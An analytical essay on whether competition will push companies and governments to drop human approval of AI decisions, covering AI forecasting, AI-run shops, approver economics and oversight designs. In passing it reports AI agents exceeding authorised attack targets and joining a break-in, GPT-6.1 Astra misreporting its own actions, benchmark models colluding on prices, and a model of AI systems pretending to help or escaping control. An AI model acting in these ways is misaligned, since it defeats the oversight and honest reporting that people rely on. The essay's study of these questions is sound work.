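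AI systems may also do well by copying market prices. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the price on a betting market, which is already a good estimate of the probability. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had convincingly beaten the price. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest, so they may have tied partly because both were close to the market. An AI that needs a market price would be little help to a board deciding whether to close a factory, because nobody is betting on the result.

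Betting profits are evidence of independent skill, since a forecaster who only copied the market couldn't make money from it. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's AI bet where it disagreed with the market and increased a $100,000 portfolio by 6 per cent between June and September, and that a Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's result is among the best in the history of Kalshi, the betting site he used, so it is a poor guide to what a typical AI forecaster would earn. In the share-trading tests described earlier, the models as a group had no useful skill at picking shares.

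Strategy also requires conditional forecasts, which these contests rarely test. A board deciding whether to buy a company, for example, wants to know what its profits will be if it does and if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead the board, because companies that make acquisitions may earn more than others because they were already successful, not because of the acquisitions. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

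Few of these results concern distant events. Questions in the Metaculus Cup cover about four months, and a forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead. But good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. A company choosing a ten-year strategy therefore has no reliable evidence about whether its directors or an AI would judge better.

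### Research projects and AI-run businesses

Unlike a forecaster, who is given a question to answer, a manager has to notice which questions need answering and keep doing so for months. In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Extra time therefore helped people more than machines, the opposite of what one would expect if machines could easily use their speed to think more deeply.

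Those agents are now badly out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research? (2026)* tested newer ones on the central questions of two unpublished research papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' own authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors, having already found one answer, may have undervalued a different one. But six days is a long time for a fast machine, so lack of thinking time probably wasn't the main problem.

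OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work within the company. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, and the agents had become more successful since January. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without help, and OpenAI used an AI system to classify them. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. This is weaker evidence of a limitation, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code to implement it, and the company's policy has people set research priorities.

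The start-up Andon Labs has given AI agents whole businesses to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company rented a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and managed the staff. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), just over $60,000 was left after five months. The shop had taken about $20,000 in sales and spent about the same on AI. Rent and AI would have cost about $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for wages and stock, so the shop's true losses were probably larger. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports losses of $62,000 after four months.

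Thinking faster would not have prevented Luna's worst mistakes. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and it approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and that AI agents often fail to act unless prompted.

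Another Andon Labs project, an AI-run café in Stockholm, started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks, but that is too short a time to judge a business, especially one that attracts customers curious about its AI manager.

Simulations allow a fairer comparison because each model faces the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an AI runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, dealing with difficult suppliers and late deliveries. The AI's score is its average result over five attempts. Andon Labs, which designed the test, calculated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Andon Labs had three leading models compete in the summer of 2026, and that Claude Opus 5 finished with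 the highest average balance, $11,182. Competition reduces every model's profits, so comparing these results with $63,000 makes the models look worse than they were.

### What an approver adds

An approver can lose a company money by making it wait or by rejecting a good proposal. Faster approval reduces only the loss from waiting. Suppose an AI proposes 100 investments, where each good one earns $5 million and each bad one loses $20 million. The approver stops half of the bad ones but rejects a tenth of the good ones.

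| | 10 of the 100 are bad | 2 of the 100 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the approver prevents | $100 million | $20 million |
| Profits the approver gives up | $45 million | $49 million |
| Approver's contribution | +$55 million | −$29 million |

The approver is equally skilled in both cases, but loses the company money when the AI is better. Suppose waiting for approval costs another $10 million in total. In the second case, an approver who decided instantly would save the company that amount, but it would still be $29 million worse off than with no approver.

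In general, if a share *b* of proposals is bad, the approver adds an average of

*g* = *bsL* − (1 − *b*)*fG*

to each proposal, before counting the cost of delay. *L* is the loss from a bad proposal and *G* the profit from a good one, while *s* and *f* are the shares of bad and good proposals that the approver rejects. With the figures above, *g* becomes negative once fewer than about 1 in 21 proposals are bad.

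The company could keep the approver and ask for fewer rejections. If the approver rejected only 1 per cent of good proposals but still stopped half of the bad ones, approval would add about $15 million in the second case, more than the $10 million cost of waiting. Approval can also be worthwhile when failures are rare but very expensive. If each bad investment lost $100 million instead of $20 million, the original approver would add $51 million even with only two bad proposals in a hundred. But it is hard to learn to recognise bad proposals when they are so rare.

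Experiments suggest that people often overrule AI in the wrong cases. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better than people, but the combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI.

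These averages support the third premise in any domain where AI already judges better than people. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, as an approver does, while creative tasks showed gains. But most experiments used older AI systems and short tasks, and few participants had as much at stake as a company director. Participants may also have had little practice at recognising when the AI was wrong.

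The Kickstarter tournament produced a similar result with newer models. Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the 0.74 for the model's ranking alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this the "augmentation trap", in which a person who checks a better judge adds errors. However, they combined the two rankings by formula after both judges had finished. A real approver could read the model's reasons and might reject only the choices that contained an obvious mistake.

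How people use the advice also makes a difference. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved forecast accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent. But Csaszar and his co-authors cite research by Kanis and colleagues, who found that AI changed how people thought about strategic decisions but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate, especially when they were short of time. They also cite Camuffo and colleagues, who found that an AI assistant's design affected whether people examined its advice critically or simply let it decide. A company may therefore get much less from directors who have a few minutes with a chatbot than from directors who have more time and a tool that encourages questions.

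### Chess with and without a clock

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played the first "advanced chess" match, in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They won largely because they knew which program to consult in each position and when to look further. As the programs improved, people had less to add, and Gwern thinks human players eventually made their teams worse.

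Correspondence chess is an example of human-approved AI where the delay for approval doesn't put players at a disadvantage. Players usually have several days for each move, and the main international federation lets them use computers, but the person makes the final choice. Top-level games now almost always end in draws. Either people add very little, or their contribution doesn't show because their opponents also have excellent computers and enough time to avoid losing. The draws also fit the idea of diminishing returns, since more computing rarely finds a win once both sides have analysed a position thoroughly.

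Chess favours machines more than most strategic problems do. A chess program has complete information about the board, including every legal move, and can test millions of continuations without playing them. A company can't see its rival's plans or try an acquisition a million times. People may therefore have more to add in business than in chess, particularly when they know something that nobody has written down. For example, a director who has worked with the target company's managers may know that they will resign after a takeover. The director could tell the AI, but might not realise that this mattered until they saw a proposal that depended on those managers staying.

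### Accuracy and aims

A person may also reject a proposal because it serves the wrong aim. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that closing a factory will raise profits by $10 million, but the board keeps it open because closing it would ruin the town. A test that measured only profit would count this as a $10 million mistake, even though the board understood the forecast and chose to protect the town.

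Andon Labs faced a similar choice about Luna's treatment of its staff. According to etailment, Petersson was pleased that Luna was kind to employees, although more ruthless models had made more money in other tests. An owner who wanted only profit would have preferred one of those models. The competing models in Vending-Bench also began to coordinate their prices. This could be illegal for real companies, but a benchmark that counts only money would reward it if it raised the models' balances.

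Directors can also use aims as an excuse for poor judgement. A director may say he dislikes a proposal because it conflicts with the company's values, when he has misunderstood the figures. A company could make this harder by asking its directors to write down, before they see the AI's proposals, what they would give up profit for. If the board has already said it would accept $10 million less profit to keep the factory open, its refusal to close the factory is consistent with its aims. If it has named no such aim, the refusal is more likely to be a mistake.

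## From better performance to displacement

A company whose directors reject too many good proposals earns less than it could, but it may operate that way for decades. The fourth premise of the uniform selection claim is that poor performers shrink, fail or copy their rivals. How soon that happens depends on how large the disadvantage is and how often companies see the results of their decisions.

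### How fast a better method spreads

Selection can act on human approval if companies differ in how they approve AI proposals, keep to their methods, and do better or worse because of them. The better method then spreads through growth or copying. In Hendrycks's example of copying, Google's Chrome drew users away from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Microsoft is still one of the world's largest companies, but its old browser is gone. Companies could likewise survive while human approval disappears.

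Suppose companies with human-approved AI and companies with autonomous AI compete in one market. In each cycle, the human-approved companies grow by a factor of *G* and the autonomous ones by (1 + *s*)*G*. If *p* is the autonomous companies' share of the market, their odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply by 1 + *s* each cycle. Going from half the market to 90 per cent raises the odds from 1 to 9, which takes ln 9/ln(1 + *s*) cycles:

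| Advantage per cycle (*s*) | Cycles needed | If a cycle lasts a day | If a cycle lasts four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 221 | 221 days | 883 years |
| 5 per cent | 45 | 45 days | 180 years |
| 50 per cent | 5.4 | 5 days | 22 years |

Selection is therefore also slower in domains where results take longer to appear. With a 5 per cent advantage, autonomous companies would take over most of a contest with daily results within two months. If each decision took four years to show results, the same change would take 180 years, and few of today's companies, laws or AI systems would last that long.

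A method that starts out rare needs even longer. At 5 per cent per cycle, going from 1 per cent of the market to half takes another 94 cycles. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this result for competing lines of AI systems. It also shows that an advantage grows in proportion to the number of cycles, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. If luck typically moves the odds by 20 per cent in one cycle, a 5 per cent advantage takes about 16 cycles to match the accumulated effect of luck. With four-year cycles, that is more than 60 years in which a manager could easily conclude that the worse method was better.

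Approval delay alone would rarely produce a 5 per cent advantage in a slow domain. Suppose companies earn a 20 per cent profit on their capital in each cycle and reinvest all of it, and that waiting for approval costs 1 per cent of the profit. The autonomous companies grow by a factor of 1.2 and the others by 1.198, so *s* is only about 0.17 per cent. The autonomous companies would then take about 1,300 cycles to go from half the market to 90 per cent.

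Hendrycks argues that selection depends on the number of generations, not how long they take, and that many generations of AI could pass within minutes. This argument works well for traits that developers can test within minutes, such as the ability to fix a program. But a company that replaces its AI every day will still wait years to learn whether its acquisitions went better without a board.

### What could speed it up

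An AI system that judged much better than the people approving its proposals could give autonomous companies a 50 per cent advantage, enough to take over even the slow market in about 22 years. Quicker approval wouldn't prevent this displacement, because better judgement would be causing it.

Companies can also copy a rival's method before anyone knows whether it works. Suppose a tenth of the companies that still require approval drop it each year because a competitor has done so or a consultant recommends it. The share of companies requiring approval would fall from 50 to 10 per cent in about 15 years, even if approval never hurt their performance.

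*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares selection with learning in a mathematical model. Under selection alone, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best type is rare at first. That limitation disappears if individuals learn from experience and pass on what they learn. If they also create several variants of themselves and keep the best, they adapt faster still. Companies can learn, so the 180-year figure is a poor forecast of how long human approval will last. It shows only that if approval disappears from slow domains within a generation, competition between companies with different results is unlikely to be the main cause.

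A single decisive loss can also make selection happen sooner. A country that loses a war because it fired its interceptors a minute late may not get a second chance. But a disaster can remove autonomous systems just as suddenly. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) imagines many copies of an AI agent that can either finish a task or follow a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations, only the copies that finish the task reproduce, and in the other 20 per cent, only those that follow the rule do. A population that always finishes the task grows fastest at first, then dies out in the first generation that rewards following the rule. The population that grows fastest in the long run has 80 per cent of its copies finish the task and 20 per cent follow the rule.

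Real disasters are rarely so complete, but a partial one can still cancel a steady advantage. Suppose autonomous companies gain 5 per cent per cycle on human-approved ones, but a fault in the software they share occasionally destroys 90 per cent of their business. Human-approved companies escape because their approvers notice the fault. The autonomous companies then lose ground in the long run if the fault strikes more than once in about 48 cycles. With daily cycles, they would stay ahead unless it struck about every seven weeks. With four-year cycles, one such disaster about every 190 years would cancel their advantage. Rare disasters therefore protect human approval much better in slow domains than in fast ones, provided that the approvers notice the fault.

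### Buying into slow domains

Selection within a slow domain may not matter if the winners of fast contests can take it over from outside. This is the best argument for the uniform selection claim, because human approval could end in a domain even if the delay it causes is harmless there. Kulveit and colleagues suggest how this might happen when they describe economic power reshaping politics and culture.

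*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* gives a more detailed version of this argument. In its account, AI systems make purchasing and investment decisions at microsecond speeds, which draws money away from the parts of the economy that serve people. The winners then pay for political campaigns and control the media. In the paper's simulations, people's capacity to govern falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they can formally contest AI decisions. The paper proposes remedies including capital controls and limits on corporate political speech, to stop power in one domain from spreading to others. The simulations assume strong links between the domains, so they can't show how strong those links are.

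Companies that win in a fast domain can use their profits to bring autonomous AI into a slow one only if those profits are large compared with the price of what they want to buy. They must also keep the profits instead of spending them on the next round of competition, and they must end the requirement for human approval in whatever they take over.

High-speed share trading earns too little for its winners to buy a large part of the world's listed companies. Its races are worth about $5 billion a year, while those companies are worth over $90 trillion. The winners spend part of their earnings on faster equipment, but even if they saved every dollar and share prices stayed the same, they would need 1,800 years to buy a tenth of the companies. Buying half in 20 years would take $2.25 trillion a year, or 450 times what the races are worth.

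Political influence is much cheaper than buying companies. The 2024 US federal elections cost about $15 billion, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money. A few billion dollars could therefore do far more to change the laws that require human approval than to buy the companies that use it. But companies that benefit from those laws can spend money on politics too.

AI developers are a much larger source of money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 1.4 per cent of the value of the world's listed companies. But OpenAI earns its money by selling AI, and it can sell to customers who approve each of the AI's actions as well as to those who let it act without approval. Similarly, records of what agents did in fast domains might help a developer train a model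 with better strategic judgement, but a board could subscribe to that model and still vote on its proposals.

Military force could have a larger effect than money, since a country that wins a war in the first hour may be able to dictate how the loser is governed. But a conqueror needn't make all its decisions the way it made them in the war. A government can let its interceptors fire without approval and still require its parliament to ratify treaties. A trading firm that bought a railway would have a financial reason to abolish the railway's board only if railways made more money without boards. Spillover can therefore change who controls a slow domain without removing human approval from it. The danger is that the new owners will remove it anyway because they assume that what worked in trading will work everywhere.

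### Dropping approval out of fear

Governments and companies may also stop requiring approval because of mistaken beliefs about their rivals. Lohn suggests that in cyber conflict, fear of an adversary's AI may do more to bring AI into strategic decisions than real improvements in AI capabilities. He offers no data, but the effect is plausible.

Suppose a government expects letting AI act alone to lead to mistakes costing $1 billion. It also sees a small chance that slow approval will give its rival a decisive advantage, at a cost of $100 billion. If delegating would remove that danger, the government should delegate whenever it puts the chance above 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, it would delegate even though it thinks approval is 98 per cent likely to do no harm. The rival may notice and delegate too, which would seem to confirm the first government's fear.

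The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it had already accelerated its missile programme and kept building.

False beliefs about approval would be hardest to correct in slow domains, where results take years. In the meantime, organisations may judge themselves by something easier to measure. Lo and Zhao find that when AI agents evaluate their improvements against the wrong target, searching harder brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves. A company that judged managers by how quickly they made decisions could similarly abolish approval, record an immediate improvement and learn years later that its acquisitions had got worse.

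Lo and Zhao add that selection on real results can eventually correct such errors, but may do so slowly. If dropping approval put companies at a 5 per cent disadvantage per cycle, the companies that had kept it would need 45 cycles to grow from a tenth of the market to half, which is another 180 years if each cycle lasts four years. Human approval could disappear where it doesn't hurt performance, or even where it helps, and not return for a long time. The uniform selection claim would then be right about the outcome but wrong about the cause.

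### Law and liability

The law in much of the United States already requires humans to approve company mergers. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, a company's board must approve any merger agreement, and directors must be natural persons. Directors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act carefully and loyally on the company's behalf.

Delaware's courts have punished directors for deciding too fast. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's supreme court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent because they had approved the company's sale after a meeting of about two hours, without learning enough about its value. Delaware then allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the threat is weaker today. But directors who approved an AI's merger proposal within a minute would struggle to argue that they had informed themselves.

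Companies may also have to pay for their AI's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was under C$1,000, but a company held liable on the same principle for a failed acquisition or a faulty medical device would have a strong reason to check its AI's work. Where mistakes are cheap, a company may prefer to pay the occasional claim.

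Some new laws directly require human approval. On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect in July 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that employers may not rely solely on AI to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on it, a person must corroborate the decision using the AI's underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, the employer may not use the AI's output. The act doesn't define "primarily", so employers and workers will probably fight over its meaning in court.

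The act covers only a small part of management. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. But other Californian legislation extends the principle to medicine. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

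Europe has similar rules but has delayed some of them. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated systems. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies that build their operations around autonomous AI before then may find it expensive to bring people back, which would give them more reason to lobby for another delay.

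### Penalties that produce false approval

A law can make a company collect signatures without making anyone think about what they sign. Lo and Zhao's coevolution paper includes a model of this problem, in which people punish AI systems that serve themselves instead of helping people. A system can accept the punishment, start helping, pretend to help, or escape human control. In one example, helping costs a tenth of a system's growth, pretending costs 15 per cent and escaping costs 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge one case in ten, except that the pretenders always fool them. Growth, as a share of the maximum, depends on the penalty:

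| Response | 10 per cent penalty | 30 per cent penalty | 90 per cent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the punishment | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Help people | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Pretend to help | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Escape control | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Helping is the best response only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A lighter penalty is too small to be worth avoiding. A heavier one makes pretending more attractive than helping, because inspectors sometimes punish a helpful system by mistake but never catch one that is pretending.

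Companies have similar choices under a law that requires approval. They can break it, review each decision properly, have someone sign without reading, or move the work to another state. Heavier fines could therefore lead to more signing without reading. Making it harder to pretend may be more effective. If pretending cost 20 per cent in Lo and Zhao's example, helping would be the best response to any penalty above 12 per cent, however heavy. California's act seems to work this way. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that a person can't merely approve the AI's decision but must also bring evidence, which takes much of the effort of a real review.

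### GPT-6.1 Astra

AI developers may hold back a system that ignores its limits even when no law requires it. During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then made obedience to limits a selling point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its new flagship model, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when running without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test itself, but its decision to advertise the result suggests that it expected customers to care.

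The next version did worse. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In some tests, the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

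The case resembles the model by Brennan and colleagues, in which agents that always finish the task do well until the environment rewards conduct. GPT-6.1 Astra might have beaten its predecessor in a contest that measured only completed tasks, but OpenAI also judged its behaviour, and the model failed. The result was much milder than extinction, however. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement.

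If OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-October, the decision delayed its next model by about a month. OpenAI accepted this delay to avoid selling a model that exceeded its authority, even though a month is a long time in the AI industry and Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI announced its decision.

Customers' trust may not have been the main reason. OpenAI was also worried about the model's dishonesty and faced political and legal pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a US Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

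The case is also better evidence of demand for AI that stays within its limits than of demand for human approval. In its September announcement, OpenAI told customers they could delegate to GPT-6 Astra "with greater confidence". Customers who believe this may require human approval for fewer of the model's actions.

### Competitors outside the rules

Rules that require human approval usually bind only some competitors. California's act doesn't apply to a company that employs people only in Texas. TechRadar quotes Newsom as saying that his state had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership". It adds that an agreement the US government had just made with leading AI companies was only "morally binding". Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that the California Chamber of Commerce campaigned in 2025 against AI regulation that it said could make the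 state less competitive.

How much this matters depends on how much time approval takes. Suppose a Californian company with 10,000 employees fires or disciplines 500 people a year, and each case needs two hours of human review. That comes to 1,000 hours a year, or about 0.005 per cent of the hours its staff work. Even if a Texan rival turned the whole saving into extra growth every year, it would need about 44,000 years to go from half of their shared market to 90 per cent.

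Some rules also bind every company that wants to serve a market. A hospital in Los Angeles has to follow California law even if its owner is in Texas. If that law requires a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis, few patients will fly to another state to avoid the check.

The objection is much stronger where requiring human approval is a serious disadvantage and no government can enforce a rule on everyone. Countries at war can't rely on a court to make their enemies wait for approval. A country that requires approval for missile defence would bear the full disadvantage itself.

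Customers could reward human approval where governments can't require it. Lo and Zhao's coevolution paper describes how such rewards might work among AI systems that share software and can therefore fail together. After a failure, people restore the systems that have helped them. If they restore only those systems, a failure occurs in one generation out of 20, and helping reduces a system's growth by a tenth, the fastest-growing type spends half its activity helping people.

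But this reward disappears if people can't tell which systems are helpful, or if the systems learn to restore themselves. Checking also takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, each person does better by leaving it to others. Customers who want human-approved AI could face the same problem. A company that only claims to review its AI's decisions will win as much trust as one that does, unless somebody checks.

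## Keeping human authority without approving every act

Approval delay would matter much less if people could control an AI system without approving each action. The fifth premise of the uniform selection claim is that they can't. Companies and governments already use several arrangements that shorten the delay or make it harmless, though each gives people less control than approving every act would.

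### Standing rules with limits

Under a standing rule, people approve actions in advance, so the AI doesn't have to wait for permission each time. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls the actions that such rules permit a "delegation envelope". In one example, an AI agent rebooks an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher. It must also use flight data less than 15 minutes old. For an international trip or a fare increase above $200, it has to ask a person. Armesto and Kolb present this as a framework for future testing and don't report how well it works in practice.

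Actions that are each permissible can be unacceptable together. A company may let an employee draft and approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both for the same payment. A standing rule for an AI therefore needs limits on whole sequences of actions.

Keeping human authority also requires limits on delegation. Suppose an agent that may spend $200 creates ten sub-agents, each of those creates ten more, and each of those another ten. If all 1,111 agents have the same limit, together they can spend about $222,000. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that the legal document authorising an agent should state whether and how far it may delegate, because nobody could review sub-agents that appear at machine speed.

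*Delegation Rights* (2026), which is about agents that use people's online accounts, argues that permission should cover one specific task and that the user should be able to withdraw it. Withdrawal lets people correct a rule they wrote badly, but it can't undo what the agent has already done.

### Approval above a threshold

A company can also keep the delay for only a few actions. One simple rule, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the agent checks with a person when its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit. An overconfident agent will trigger the first condition too rarely, so the other two matter more.

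Irreversibility alone is too broad a test. The guide's examples of irreversible actions include sending an email, and a manager who had to approve every email would soon have a backlog. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person.

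Approval requests also have to come early. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that approval prompts can be too frequent, too technical, or too late to affect the real decision. Suppose a board first hears about a merger after its AI has negotiated for six months and turned away other buyers. The directors can still refuse, but they may have no good alternative. They could avoid this by requiring approval to open talks as well as to sign the deal. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends approval at significant checkpoints and regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

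### Vetoes and later review

Under a veto arrangement, the AI announces what it plans to do, waits for a fixed period and goes ahead unless someone objects. When approval is required, the AI can't go ahead until someone gives it. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling companies' AI agents, an action that needs approval is cancelled or stays on hold if nobody answers.

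Suppose a manager answers 19 out of 20 proposals within a day each, but the other takes 30 days because she is away. The average delay is 2.45 days. With a two-day veto period, no proposal would wait more than two days, but the one that arrived in her absence would go ahead unread. She may also stop reading proposals when she is in the office, because after letting 200 profitable ones through she has little reason to study the next. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, which models AI systems that choose business models for competing firms, asks whether people would disrupt a profitable AI-run strategy even if they could.

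Reviewing actions afterwards removes the delay, but mistakes can spread before anyone finds them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how leading AI developers supervise the agents that do much of their research. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reading them all at that rate would take nearly two years, though staff would presumably work faster in an emergency.

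A company can detect a problem quickly and still be slow to stop it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Reviewing actions afterwards is therefore safest when the company can easily reverse them.

### Agreements that slow everyone

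If all competitors agree to wait for human approval, none falls behind by waiting. Batch auctions have a similar effect among share traders. But each competitor may gain by breaking the agreement to wait.

Suppose two companies both require human approval of each act. If only one drops the requirement, it takes $3 million of business from its rival but makes mistakes costing $1 million, for a net gain of $2 million. If its rival has already dropped the requirement, doing the same cuts the company's loss from $3 million to $1 million. Either way, dropping it is $2 million better, so both companies do, and each ends up $1 million worse off than if both had kept it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $4 million to prevent this.

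AI developers are much more tempted to drop human approval. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that sessions with its AI model Claude spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Removing all that waiting would make the work five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues expect competitive pressure to remove people from the process, partly because developers believe an early lead could become permanent. An agreement among developers to keep human approval would have to cover every serious competitor and include inspections, because a company could secretly drop approval inside its laboratories.

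### One company's year

Most companies would need to combine these arrangements. Suppose a refrigerator maker with annual sales of $200 million lets AI run most of its business. In January the directors spend two days deciding how to control it:

| Decision | Number in the year | Arrangement | Delay for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online price changes within 5 per cent of the list price | 400,000 | Standing rule | None |
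| Orders for parts up to $50,000 | 3,000 | Standing rule; a person later reviews 1 per cent | None |
| Advertising campaigns | 40 | Veto period | 2 days |
| Larger purchases and product recalls | 25 | An executive's approval | Up to 1 day |
| An acquisition, a factory closure and a new product line | 3 | The board's approval | 10 days |
| Launches of new models | 6 | Industry agreement on safety tests | 60 days, for every competitor |

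In March a fire closes a factory that makes compressors, and the AI decides to buy $2 million worth from another supplier before rivals do. It could have avoided asking for approval by placing 40 orders of $50,000 each, but the directors foresaw this and limited spending without approval to $200,000 per supplier per week. The AI therefore buys $200,000 worth at once and asks an executive to approve the rest, which takes her four hours. If the price rises by 1 per cent in that time, the delay costs the company $18,000.

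A rival cuts its prices in June. The AI can follow by up to 5 per cent but needs approval to go further. If the directors had instead limited each change to 5 per cent of the previous day's price, ten daily cuts could have lowered prices by 40 per cent without anyone's approval.

In September the AI announces an advertising campaign while the marketing manager is on holiday. Nobody objects within two days, so the company publishes a false claim about how long its refrigerators keep food fresh. It can withdraw the advertisements, but some customers have already seen them. The company could have avoided this by naming a deputy or by requiring approval for claims about food safety.

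The board considers the acquisition in October. No standing rule could replace the directors' ten days of deliberation, because in January nobody knew which company would be for sale.

In November the person who checks a random 1 per cent of parts orders finds that one supplier has lost its safety certificate. If the AI had placed 100 orders with that supplier, the chance of checking at least one would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. If it had placed only one, the chance would be 1 per cent. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch repeated mistakes than rare ones, which is another reason to require approval for the largest purchases.

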